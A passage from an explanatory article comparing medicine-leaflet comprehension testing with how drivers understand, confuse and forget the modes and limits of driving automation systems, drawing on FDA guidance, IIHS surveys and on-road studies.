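A leaflet passes only if 90% of participants find the information and 90% of those show that they understand it. Kim Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines regulator, explains in *User test* that this amounts to 81% overall (0.90 × 0.90). In a group of 20, that means 16 people. The leaflet must reach this mark on every question, so a good score on storage cannot make up for a poor one on overdoses.

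Twenty people are enough to expose a confusing paragraph but too few to measure comprehension precisely. If only 70% of all patients could answer a question, there would still be about a 24% chance that at least 16 out of 20 would get it right. The 16 can also be different people for each question. *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it fit-for-purpose?* reports that an information sheet for a medical trial met the target on 18 of 21 questions, yet only 3 of the 20 participants answered all 21 correctly.

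Leaflets that comply with European rules do not always do well when researchers test them again. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, reviewed 28 reports on regulators' efforts to improve written information about medicines. In a study of three compliant leaflets, people found only 75% of the topics they looked for but understood about 90% of what they found. They therefore found and understood roughly 68% of the topics, well below the 81% requirement, and nearly all of the shortfall came from difficulty finding the information. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the European Commission has said that the language in leaflets is often too complex.

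Sherwood's slides include a warning for companies that resist testing: "Haven't complained is not the same as being satisfied." Tesla used the same argument about complaints in California.

### The FDA's three kinds of study

In the European test, people receive the leaflet and say what they would do. For non-prescription drugs, the FDA can ask companies for up to three kinds of study, each closer to real use than the last.

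A label comprehension study asks people to apply the label to an invented customer. One of the FDA's sample questions is whether it is okay for Sally, who is pregnant, to take Drug X. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of being right, so the FDA wants interviewers to follow up with an open question. The company must set a target for each major message in advance, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. A result meets the target only if its whole 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) lies above the target. This is much stricter than the European rule. A score of 16 out of 20 has an interval from about 56% to 94%, so it could not meet even a 60% target. The FDA also states that these studies "do not predict consumer behavior".

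In a self-selection study, people say whether a drug is right for them, given their own medical history. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) describes several ways to score the answers, and the result can depend on which one is used. Suppose that 1,000 people read a label, and 100 of them have a condition that makes the drug dangerous. If 880 of the other 900 choose to take it and 60 of the 100 decline, then 940 of the 1,000 (94%) have chosen correctly, but only 60% of the people the warning was for have done so.

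In an actual-use study, people choose the drug in conditions as close as possible to a real purchase, take it at home and often keep a diary. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, caution that all three kinds of study probably make the label seem more effective than it is. Participants in the first two have the label in front of them when they answer, and diary-keepers know that someone will read the diary.

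### Passing the first test and failing the next

Omeprazole is a heartburn drug now sold without a prescription. Catlin and Brass report that 95% of participants in its label comprehension study understood that the dose was one tablet, and 91% understood that they should take it for 14 days in a row and see a health professional before continuing longer. In the actual-use study, however, 19% of participants did not meet all six of the label's conditions for choosing the drug, and 21% did not follow the recommended course.

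Part of the explanation is that the comprehension study scored messages one at a time, whereas a buyer has to satisfy all the conditions together. If people got each of six independent conditions right 96.5% of the time, only about 81% would get all six right. That share falls further when the conditions are harder. The label for lovastatin, a statin, also scored around 90% or better on individual messages, but FDA reviewers found that only 3 of 209 people who thought they could start taking it right away were right on every criterion.

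Drivers face the same kind of problem with an operational design domain. A driver may know that a system needs a divided highway, clear lane markings and decent weather, but still misjudge whether the current road and weather qualify.

The same difficulty arises with steps in a sequence. Yang and colleagues describe a 710-person test of a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Of the participants, 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose and 90.3% that they should call emergency services immediately, but only 81.1% understood the full sequence of checking, giving the drug and calling.

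People also depart from a label for reasons other than misunderstanding it. Catlin and Brass cite several studies in which fewer than half of consumers said they read the whole label before taking a non-prescription medicine. In a study of another class of heartburn drug, 68% said the label had little or no influence on their decision. Some people believe they can choose their own dose whatever the label says. They are more likely to exceed the limit, and simpler wording would do little to change their minds.

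Evidence that better labels change behaviour is still limited. Yang and colleagues found moderately good evidence that redesign helps people find information, weaker evidence that it helps them understand it, and no study that directly showed fewer medication errors or injuries. In one experiment with 1,397 adults, people understood one-page summaries better than a four-page guide but made no better decisions with them. Few researchers have looked for effects on safety, which would require very large studies, so the limited evidence reflects gaps in the research as much as weaknesses in the labels.

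### Applying the tests to cars and AI assistants

Singer and Jenness's experiment gives a rough idea of how materials about a car might fare under the European rule. When asked whether the system needs visible lane lines, 96% of drivers given the DriveAssist materials answered correctly, which would have passed. The figure for the AutonoDrive materials was 76%, just short of passing. The comparison is a little unfair to the materials because the drivers answered from memory and patients can consult the leaflet, though drivers on a highway also have to rely on memory.

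A comprehension test might not have exposed Ford's 65 mph limit. The company draws up the list of key messages, and the test has no questions about limits that aren't on it. For medicines, the regulator's assessors check whether the questions cover the key messages. A similar check on a car manual would work only if the assessor knew how the engineers had designed the system.

A disclaimer that an AI assistant can make mistakes would probably pass a comprehension test easily, since it is short and familiar. The equivalent of self-selection is much harder. Users have to decide whether the assistant is likely to get their current question wrong, and a general disclaimer doesn't help them do that.

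Drug makers and researchers are looking for ways to support that decision beyond the label. The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) sets rules for selling certain drugs without a prescription if a further condition is met. Liu, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized labeling*, tested a hypothetical phone app that compares a drug's warnings with the user's medical history and shows a green check mark or a red stop sign over the box. Participants judged whether drugs were suitable for fictional patients. Among those who had heard how the app worked, the symbols raised accuracy from 93.3% to 97.7% and cut the time to a correct answer from about 19 seconds to 10. The symbols did not improve accuracy among participants who had received no explanation.

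## Losing track of which mode is active

Many limits on driving automation change during a trip, depending on which mode is active, unlike the constant rule that people who take nitrates must avoid sildenafil. Drivers have to remember the rule for each mode and also know which mode the car is in. A driver who knows every rule can still follow the wrong one if they are mistaken about the mode.

For the Dutch transport ministry, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, tested a BMW 740d with three such modes. (SOTIF is an engineering standard for hazards that arise although nothing has broken, and HMIs are human-machine interfaces, meaning displays and controls.)

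| Mode | Hands | Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted Driving Mode (Level 2) | On the wheel | On the road |
| Assisted Driving Mode Plus (Level 2) | May be off the wheel | On the road |
| Personal Pilot (Level 3) | May be off the wheel | May be off the road, but the driver must be ready to take over |

BMW's Personal Pilot allows the driver to look at a screen in a slow queue on an approved motorway, but when the queue clears, which can be a minute later, they have to drive again on the same road. BMW's manual lists more than 30 conditions for using the system, including a dry road, mobile phone reception, enough washer fluid to clean the sensors and a driver who is not wearing gloves. The car checks these conditions, but the driver can't see all of them from behind the wheel, so the mode may end unexpectedly.

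Having more modes seems to make the problem worse. Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler compared drives that alternated between Levels 2 and 3 with drives that offered only Level 2. Drivers made more mode errors when they alternated, according to Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*

### From cockpits to cars

Researchers first studied mode confusion in aviation. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was descending towards Strasbourg. Its pilots could set the autopilot's descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob for both. Investigators could not establish for certain what the crew had intended, but thought it likely that they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, which means losing roughly 1,000 feet a minute at approach speed. The autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where a very similar setting meant 3,300 feet a minute.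 The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

In 1995 Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with automation, published an influential paper on mode errors, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* They defined mode awareness as a supervisor's ability "to track and to anticipate the behavior of automated systems" (quoted in Czupi and Shi, *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, 2025). The definition includes anticipation because automation can change mode without a command from the supervisor.

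Drivers made similar errors once cars could steer. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe three on-road studies of the Tesla Model S. Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, recorded her experience of driving one for six months, and her most frequent problem was mode confusion. The automation lever was directly below the turn signal lever, so several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, some drivers believed the car was steering itself when only cruise control, or no automation, was on. They often discovered the mistake from the car's unexpected behaviour or from the researcher beside them rather than from the display. None of the confusion in the three studies led to a hazard, though drivers in a study may be unusually alert.

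### Two diagrams side by side

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann describe mode confusion mathematically. They draw the machine as a diagram of states joined by arrows, each representing an event that moves the machine from one state to another. They draw the user's mental model the same way, then run the two diagrams together.

The state of the combined system is a pair (m, u), where m is the machine's actual state and u is the state the user believes the machine is in. An event changes both m and u if the user observes it, but only m otherwise. A pair is an error state if m and u require different behaviour from the user. The user's diagram can therefore be much simpler than the machine's, provided that it distinguishes between states that require different behaviour.

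An analyst lists every pair of system state and mental-model state that events can reach from the starting pair, and checks whether any is an error state. If none is, a person who holds that mental model and keeps it up to date will not lose track of the mode. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews this family of methods, which prove mathematically whether a model of a system has a desired property. The proof covers only the diagrams, so it can't rule out that a driver will miss an icon the analyst assumed they would see.

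When a driver nudges the wheel to move away from a lorry while staying in the lane, whether lane centering stays on depends on the system. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Ford's BlueCruise stayed on when testers did this. Tesla's Autopilot stopped centering the car until the driver switched it on again. General Motors' Super Cruise suspended lane centering and could resume by itself, sometimes after a lag, but only once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

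The table describes a driver who believes lane centering stays on throughout. In each pair, the first entry is the car's actual state and the second is the driver's belief.

| System | Before steering | While steering | After the driver stops steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, Ford | (on, on) | (on, on) | (on, on) |
| Tesla Autopilot | (on, on) | (off, on) | (off, on) until the driver notices |
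| GM Super Cruise | (on, on) | (suspended, on) | (suspended, on), then (on, on) if the car is back in the middle of the lane |

The error does little harm while the driver is steering but becomes dangerous when they stop, because then nobody is steering. With Super Cruise the error may end within seconds, which also makes it harder to learn from, since the driver may look down and see nothing wrong. A driver who does notice the suspension may still misread it, for instance as a lockout, a temporary loss of access as a penalty for misuse.

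The diagrams don't show how serious each error is. The Tesla system that IIHS studied required hands on the wheel, so a driver who complied would soon feel that the car had stopped steering. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which removes that cue.

In the Nissan, a driver with the opposite belief, that steering switches the system off, will think it is off when it is still on, and may press a button to turn it back on. In a car where the same button turns the system on and off, that would turn it off.

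### What owners believe about steering

IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla vehicles who regularly used partial automation. The owners watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other and said how their own system would respond. They tended to think it would stay on and keep helping, even in cars where it would not, so regular use had evidently not corrected this belief for many of them.

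The owners' other answers matched the design of their systems better than their stated beliefs did. When IIHS showed them a video of passing a pickup whose trailer was weaving, owners whose systems shared the steering were 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane and 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may learn to leave the wheel alone because repeatedly switching a system back on is a nuisance. If so, people can adapt to a rule through habit without being able to state it, and quizzing them about how the system works would not reveal what they had learned.

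These are stated intentions, and people who buy a Tesla may differ from people who buy a Nissan. But hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel.

### Who is driving after the driver steps in

*Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Delft University of Technology, asked 838 licensed drivers who would control speed, distance and steering after they braked, steered or accelerated. It compared the answers for partial automation with the rules in nine brands' manuals.

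After turning the wheel, 94% of people thought they would be steering. They were almost evenly split on what would happen to the other controls, and 46% thought that steering would also make them responsible for speed. In all nine brands, the car would still have controlled the speed. Someone who wrongly believes they have taken over the speed will probably discover the mistake quickly and safely, but the split means that no rule would match everyone's expectations.

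Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so few of the people who were wrong appear to have doubted themselves. However, the survey's wording may have contributed to the errors. It introduced the scenarios by saying that certain actions "may disengage" the automation, which could have encouraged people to expect everything to switch off. In addition, only about half of respondents had tried adaptive cruise control, and only a third had tried lane keeping.

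People expected more of conditional automation (Level 3) than of Level 2. After braking in a Level 2 car, 77% thought they would be steering themselves, compared with 52% in a Level 3 car. A driver who brakes in an emergency and waits for the car to steer could be badly wrong, even though it is reasonable to expect a more capable system to keep helping.

The BMW tests produced a different kind of mismatch, in which the driver expected an action to change the mode and it did not. Personal Pilot had been on for only a few seconds when the traffic ahead sped up and the car prompted the driver to take over. He floored the accelerator, but nothing happened. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that he was touching the steering wheel too lightly for the car to detect his grip. Pressing the accelerator ends Level 3 driving only when the car detects a grip on the wheel.

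The car was following a United Nations regulation, so BMW could not have let the pedal work alone. The researchers suggest that a spoken prompt to grip the wheel would have cleared up the confusion.

The researchers had read the manual closely before the tests but still drew part of their state diagram wrong. The manual describes Assisted Driving Mode Plus as "automatically offered", which they took to mean that the car would switch to hands-free driving by itself. The display actually shows that the mode is ready, and the mode starts when the driver lets go of the wheel. They also could not tell from the manual which mode the car would be in after Personal Pilot ended. The findings come from one car and a few test drives, and the researchers did not calculate how likely such confusion was to cause a crash. But if specialists struggle to work out the modes from a manual, ordinary owners probably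 will too.

### Sixteen drivers with two levels in one car

In September 2022, researchers from Chalmers University of Technology and Delft watched 16 commuters drive a modified Volvo XC90 around Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. The drivers could switch on Level 2 at any time, and Level 3 whenever the car offered it. A person hidden in the back seat simulated Level 3 by driving the car. A researcher had explained both systems beforehand, much as a dealer would when handing over a new car.

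Kim and colleagues counted five kinds of error.

| Error | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

The figure of four drivers in the first row comes from the paper's text. The paper's table gives 15, which is hard to reconcile with a companion paper that attributes all errors of this general type to five people.

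Not every entry reflects mode confusion. Drivers who kept hold of the wheel in Level 3 may have known which mode was active but distrusted the car. In two of the 11 cases where drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2, they kept their hands near it, as if testing what the car would do.

The three people in the last row are a clearer case. Those who explained their confusion had been using Level 2 before Level 3 began and expected to return to it. The car switched to manual driving instead, which put them in the pair (manual, Level 2), where the driver expects help with steering and gets none. All three were confused only at their first take-over request, so they may have learned the rule from that one experience.

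Drivers found it harder to learn from switching Level 2 off by accident. They pressed a pedal, lost Level 2 and did it again, because the display did not show them what they had done. One driver said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

The study shows that drivers make such errors in real traffic, even after an explanation, but not how common the errors are. If 5 of 16 drivers take their hands off the wheel in Level 2, the true rate could be from about 11% to 59%. Each driver had roughly 16 minutes of Level 3, with researchers in the car. A hidden human may also drive more smoothly than the software would.

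### Poor displays or drivers' preconceptions

One explanation for these errors is that displays don't make the active mode clear, in which case better displays should reduce them. Another is that drivers interpret the display through beliefs they got from previous cars, the news and advertising. If so, many errors should persist even with a better display and a careful explanation.

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, argue that preconceptions explain drivers' errors. They used the same 16 drivers, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They found 64 errors and traced each to one main misconception, based on what the drivers did, said at the time and explained afterwards. In 37 of the errors, the driver did something inappropriate or unnecessary, such as trying to start Level 3 in the wrong place. All but two of these seemed to come from what people had read,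 what their own cars could do, or a belief that the system would work anywhere. One driver said, "You can use it anywhere, everywhere", although the researchers had told all the drivers that Level 3 was only for highways.

The case is weaker for mode confusion itself. Novakazi and colleagues attributed 24 of 25 such errors to misunderstanding the "purpose of the system", chiefly the difference between Level 2 and Level 3. A driver could misunderstand that because of prior beliefs or an unclear display. Their four categories of cause did not include an unclear display, so they could not have attributed any errors to one.

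The two displays can still be compared, because every driver used both. The researchers designed the second to fix known problems with the first, but they counted 15 cases of mode confusion with the new display and 10 with the old one. They conclude that better displays cannot be the only solution, which seems right. But the new display was not better in every respect. In Level 2, it had only a small icon, while the old one had a large picture of a hand on a steering wheel. Drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2 seven times with the new display and four times with the old one. With so few drivers, the difference could be chance, but it is at least as consistent with displays mattering as with them not mattering.

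Both explanations can be true. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) draws on the psychological theory that experience and expectations affect what people notice. A driver who expects the car to steer may overlook a small icon of a hand but still notice a large one.

### What better displays and training achieve

Czupi and Shi ran a more direct test of wording at Germany's federal highway research institute. They showed 37 employees videos of displays for seven systems, from cruise control to remote driving. Half saw marketing-style names, such as "Ultimate Pilot". The others saw descriptive names, such as "Automated Mode", and, for most systems, a short reminder of what the driver had to do.

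The descriptive names raised the share of correct answers about the driver's role from 50% to 73%. The gain was especially large for hands-free Level 2, where people can easily assume that letting go of the wheel means handing over responsibility. Yet only 6 of the 19 people who saw the descriptive names could put them in order of automation, and none of the 18 people in the other group could order theirs. The two groups did not differ significantly on which activities, such as watching a film, they thought each system allowed.

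This is good evidence that some of the confusion comes from the display, because the two groups presumably had similar preconceptions. But participants answered questions at a computer soon after reading reminders that partly contained the answers, so the result is not evidence about driving. The names and reminders also changed together, so either could account for the gain.

The short training lesson in the IIHS study of a Mercedes-Benz display helped volunteers notice that lane centering was inactive, but often didn't help them understand why. The lane lines on the display disappear when the car's cameras can't see the markings on the road, so a driver has to infer the reason from a missing symbol.

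Most volunteers, trained or not, also struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was too far away for the car to detect, though almost all could tell when the car had detected one. A missing vehicle symbol can mean that the road is empty or that the sensors have not found a vehicle that is there. Teaching drivers what the icons mean cannot help them tell these situations apart, because the display looks the same in both. In Degani and Heymann's terms, the driver needs to observe an event that the display does not show.

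Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones, so explaining the modes is worthwhile. But the drivers in their own study still made mode errors after receiving an explanation.

Some owners don't even know that their car has the feature. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars whose makers list adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard equipment. Of these owners, 17% wrongly believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29% wrongly believed that it lacked lane keeping. An owner who is unaware of a feature and switches it on by accident may not know what is happening or how to stop it.

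Owners who were both correct and confident tended to say that they had used the feature, had received clear feedback from the car or had heard an explanation from a dealer. The survey can't show that any of these caused their better knowledge, since people interested in the technology may also seek out explanations. *I don't know if I use it* (Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2026), a reanalysis of the Delft survey, found that 6.4% of respondents did not know whether they used adaptive cruise control. People who drove less than 5,000 km a year were over-represented among them, which suggests that some drivers have too little practice.

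### Changing the modes themselves

Training changes the driver's mental model of the system, and a better display lets the driver observe more events. Carmakers can also redesign the system itself so that it has fewer error states. Tesla recalled its driver assistance software in December 2023 partly to reduce mode confusion.

Shared steering is the simplest case. Most owners already believe that lane centering stays on when they nudge the wheel, so they don't need to be taught how a system that works this way behaves. IIHS rewards this design in its ratings, and warns in *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) that switching off lane centering when the driver steers "risks disincentivizing drivers from staying physically engaged".

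Kim and colleagues, who ran the Delft survey, propose that a take-over request at the end of Level 3 should always return the car to fully manual driving. More than 90% of their respondents already expected to control speed, distance and steering after such a request. The Volvo in Gothenburg worked this way, and it still confused three of the 16 drivers, though only the first time.

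## How trouble-free use leads drivers past limits they were told about

Drivers can learn from a mode error when the car's behaviour reveals it, but they get no such correction about a limit they never reach. Each uneventful trip makes the limit seem unimportant, and after enough of them drivers may stop believing what they read about it in the manual, or stop thinking about it.

### Limits that drivers read about but never meet

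Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tracked what drivers believed about adaptive cruise control as they used it. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment. The researchers divided 51 people into three matched groups and gave each group a different description of the same system. One description was correct, one left out the problems drivers would encounter, and one included extra problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks.

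As drivers used the system, all three groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Drivers given the idealised description learned about the real problems by experiencing them. Drivers who had read about the extra problems tended to drop them from their mental models.

The drivers' behaviour also changed. Participants worked on a visual task throughout each drive, and Beggiato used their pace to measure alertness, since a driver who expects trouble will put the task aside to watch the road. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description slowed down only after experiencing the problem once. The group that expected the extra problems was already less alert to them on the second drive.

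These drivers were right to forget the extra problems, because the system didn't have them. But a driver can't distinguish a limit that doesn't exist from one that hasn't come up yet. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, studied real limits on the road. Fifteen drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. They tended to forget limits they had read about but not met, just as the drivers in the simulator had forgotten the imaginary ones.

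A study of fifteen people on one route cannot establish how quickly drivers forget limits or which kinds they forget first. But the two studies agree, and they also give carmakers a reason to be candid about limits. Trust grew steadily among the simulator drivers who knew about the problems in advance, even though they later experienced them, while it fell throughout among those who had read the idealised description. Reading about too many problems lowered trust only at the start. A full list of limits therefore seems to lose a maker little goodwill, but drivers need reminding of it, and Beggiato recommends periodic reminders on the car's display.

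### Why most drivers never meet the hazard

Suppose a hazard the system can't handle arises on one trip in 10,000, and a commuter makes 500 trips a year. The chance that the commuter avoids the hazard all year is (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. A million such commuters make 500 million trips a year, so they meet the hazard about 50,000 times a year.

| Hazard arises on | Drivers who never meet it in 500 trips | Encounters among a million drivers |
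|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 61% | 500,000 |
| 1 trip in 10,000 | 95% | 50,000 |
| 1 trip in 100,000 | 99.5% | 5,000 |

The maker is responsible for all 50,000 encounters, but a typical driver has none, so that driver's trouble-free record is weak evidence of safety. Even if the hazard arose on one trip in 200, about 8% of drivers would go a year without encountering it, and they would have no way to know they had been lucky.

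The calculation assumes that the hazard is equally likely on every trip. Real hazards cluster on certain roads and at certain times, which makes personal experience even more misleading. Someone who commutes by day may go years without approaching an unlit, stranded car at highway speed, then encounter one on the first long night drive of a holiday.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Drivers can also disregard a limit on the day they hear about it, before their knowledge of it has had time to fade. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. In the two experiments that *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed in more detail, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit an obstacle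 they were looking at.

Sixteen of the 76 participants received written instructions and the other 60 attended classroom training. The researchers told all of them to supervise continuously, emphasised the system's limits and gave examples of when to step in, including for objects in the lane. Each then spent 30 minutes following a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation.

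The obstacle was either a garbage bag or a stationary balloon made to look like a car. It came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead car, and reappeared about 3 seconds ahead when the lead car swerved out of the lane. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

None of the 21 drivers who crashed braked. About half tried to steer, and a third never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't help, as 9 of the 30 under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. Drivers hit the balloon car about as often as the bag (8 of 30, against 13 of 46), so they weren't simply judging that a bag was safe to run over.

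Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of the 21 drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act, even though the researchers had told them otherwise. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation to handle the obstacle. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed. However, drivers rated their trust afterwards, so those who had just crashed may have overstated it to explain the crash.

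Because only 76 drivers took part, the true crash rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. It might be lower on a public road, since these drivers knew they were in a study on a closed track and some may have assumed that nobody would let them crash. All 76 drove for the same half hour, so the experiments don't show whether the smooth drive led people to expect the car to handle the hazard or whether they arrived with that expectation. But they show that a driver can hear about a limit, look straight at the hazard and still wait for the car to deal with it.

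*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that users' mental model of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, while their trust in it had no effect. This is compatible with Pipkorn and colleagues' result, because they asked whether drivers trusted the automation to handle that particular obstacle, which is closer to asking what drivers thought the car would do than to measuring their general trust in it. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with hands-off automation than when driving manually.

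Victor and colleagues relate their work to the irony of automation, the problem that drivers pay less attention and become less able to take over as automation improves. Better automation doesn't necessarily cause more crashes, though. In the invented example, 50,000 encounters would produce 14,000 collisions if 28% of drivers failed to react. If engineers made the hazard ten times rarer, there would be 5,000 encounters, and at most 5,000 collisions even if no driver reacted. The improvement would still be worth having, but drivers would be less prepared for the hazards that remained.

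### Four weeks with a Volvo

IIHS and MIT's AgeLab lent Volvo S90 sedans to drivers around Boston for four weeks each and filmed them driving. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups, 29 people in all, on limited-access roads. The table shows the share of time they spent on distracting tasks that use the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming.

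| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

At first, drivers in Groups A and B were less distracted when using Pilot Assist than when driving themselves. Within two weeks, they were more distracted when using it. Drivers in Group C were distracted from the start, for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist.

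Before the trial, a researcher had given groups A and B training that emphasised the system's limits and the conditions it was designed for. Group C's training emphasised the benefits. Hearing about the limits may have made drivers careful for about two weeks, while drivers who heard mainly about the benefits may never have been careful. That would fit the AutonoDrive experiment.

The trial can't support such a simple conclusion. Group C drove after two software updates, the first of which seemed to keep the automated steering on more continuously. The researchers had also changed the recruitment criteria, and group C drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that group C's drivers may have been distracted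 from the start because they drove so much on roads where the system performs well.

The later figures for groups A and B also rest on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. One driver eating a meal could account for much of that. Group A's overall rise was not statistically significant. Some drivers may also have tried the system cautiously and then stopped using it, in which case the later figures come mostly from people who liked it.

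The trial's headline figures also need careful reading because two accounts of them differ. In a correction to its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS says that group A was 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. Reagan and colleagues later reported a ratio of about 17 for a different comparison, between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second fortnight. Compared with the first fortnight, they found the odds were about ten times as high. Hands-free driving with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% of the time to 6.2%, while group B hardly ever let go of the wheel.

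The final paper appeared in 2025, but the cars were 2017 models and filming ended in May 2019. Later systems steer more smoothly, and many track the driver's eyes, so drivers may adapt to them differently.

### Evidence that new users stay alert

In a study for the AAA Foundation, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 people in Utah who had never used Level 2 automation and gave them cars equipped with it for six to eight weeks of commuting. Before and after this period, the participants drove two interstate highways with and without automation. A device on the forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and they had to press a button when they felt it. Slow or missed responses indicate that driving is taking up more of a person's attention.

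By this measure, Strayer and colleagues found that automation increased drivers' workload. They suggest that people may pay more attention to the driving environment when the car is steering. Brain recordings from the same drives did not show higher workload, but they showed no loss of engagement either. Several earlier road studies had likewise found that new users stayed alert.

A higher workload doesn't necessarily mean better supervision. Someone using an unfamiliar system has to watch the machine as well as the road, and the button test measures only how much attention they have to spare, not whether they are directing the rest where it is needed. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers stop paying attention as soon as the car takes over. It is consistent with the results for groups A and B in Boston, whose members were less distracted with Pilot Assist at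 first.

On the simpler of the two highways, drivers using automation paid significantly less attention to driving after the weeks of commuting than before. The cars also issued more warnings as drivers gained experience. Both results suggest that drivers become less vigilant with practice, at least on easy roads.

Strayer and colleagues also found that the commuters did more non-driving tasks over time both with and without automation, so they may have just grown comfortable in a borrowed car. This could also explain part of the Boston results, because groups A and C became more distracted when driving manually too. The Utah drivers used automation less when the driving was demanding, which suggests that they still cared where the system was appropriate after becoming familiar with it.

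### What regular users believe

Field trials follow new users for weeks, but many owners have had their systems for years. IIHS surveyed 604 regular users of three systems in 2021. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, report that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable letting the car drive while they weren't watching the road, which none of the three systems permits.

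Most of the comfortable users were thinking of free-flowing highway traffic, where these systems usually perform well. But 43% of the comfortable Autopilot users also mentioned low-speed local roads, and 11% mentioned bad weather.

Trouble-free use does not fully explain drivers' beliefs, because owners with similar experiences believe different things. About a quarter of both Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users said their car had at some point done something unexpected that forced them to intervene, yet Super Cruise users were more than four times as likely to be comfortable not watching. Autopilot users were also far more relaxed overall than ProPILOT Assist users, even though 48% of them reported such a surprise.

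Differences in design may explain some of this, since only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving and only ProPILOT Assist shared the steering with the driver. Marketing may also matter. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) mentions Super Cruise commercials in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song.

The owners also differed. About 61% of Super Cruise users were 55 or older, compared with 31% of Autopilot users, and roughly 70% of both groups were men, compared with 52% of ProPILOT Assist users. The survey method varied too. Phone interviews accounted for 90% of Super Cruise users, while two-thirds of Autopilot users answered online, where people may find it easier to admit to bad habits. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effects of the driver from those of the system. Researchers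 would have to assign similar people to different cars at random to do that.

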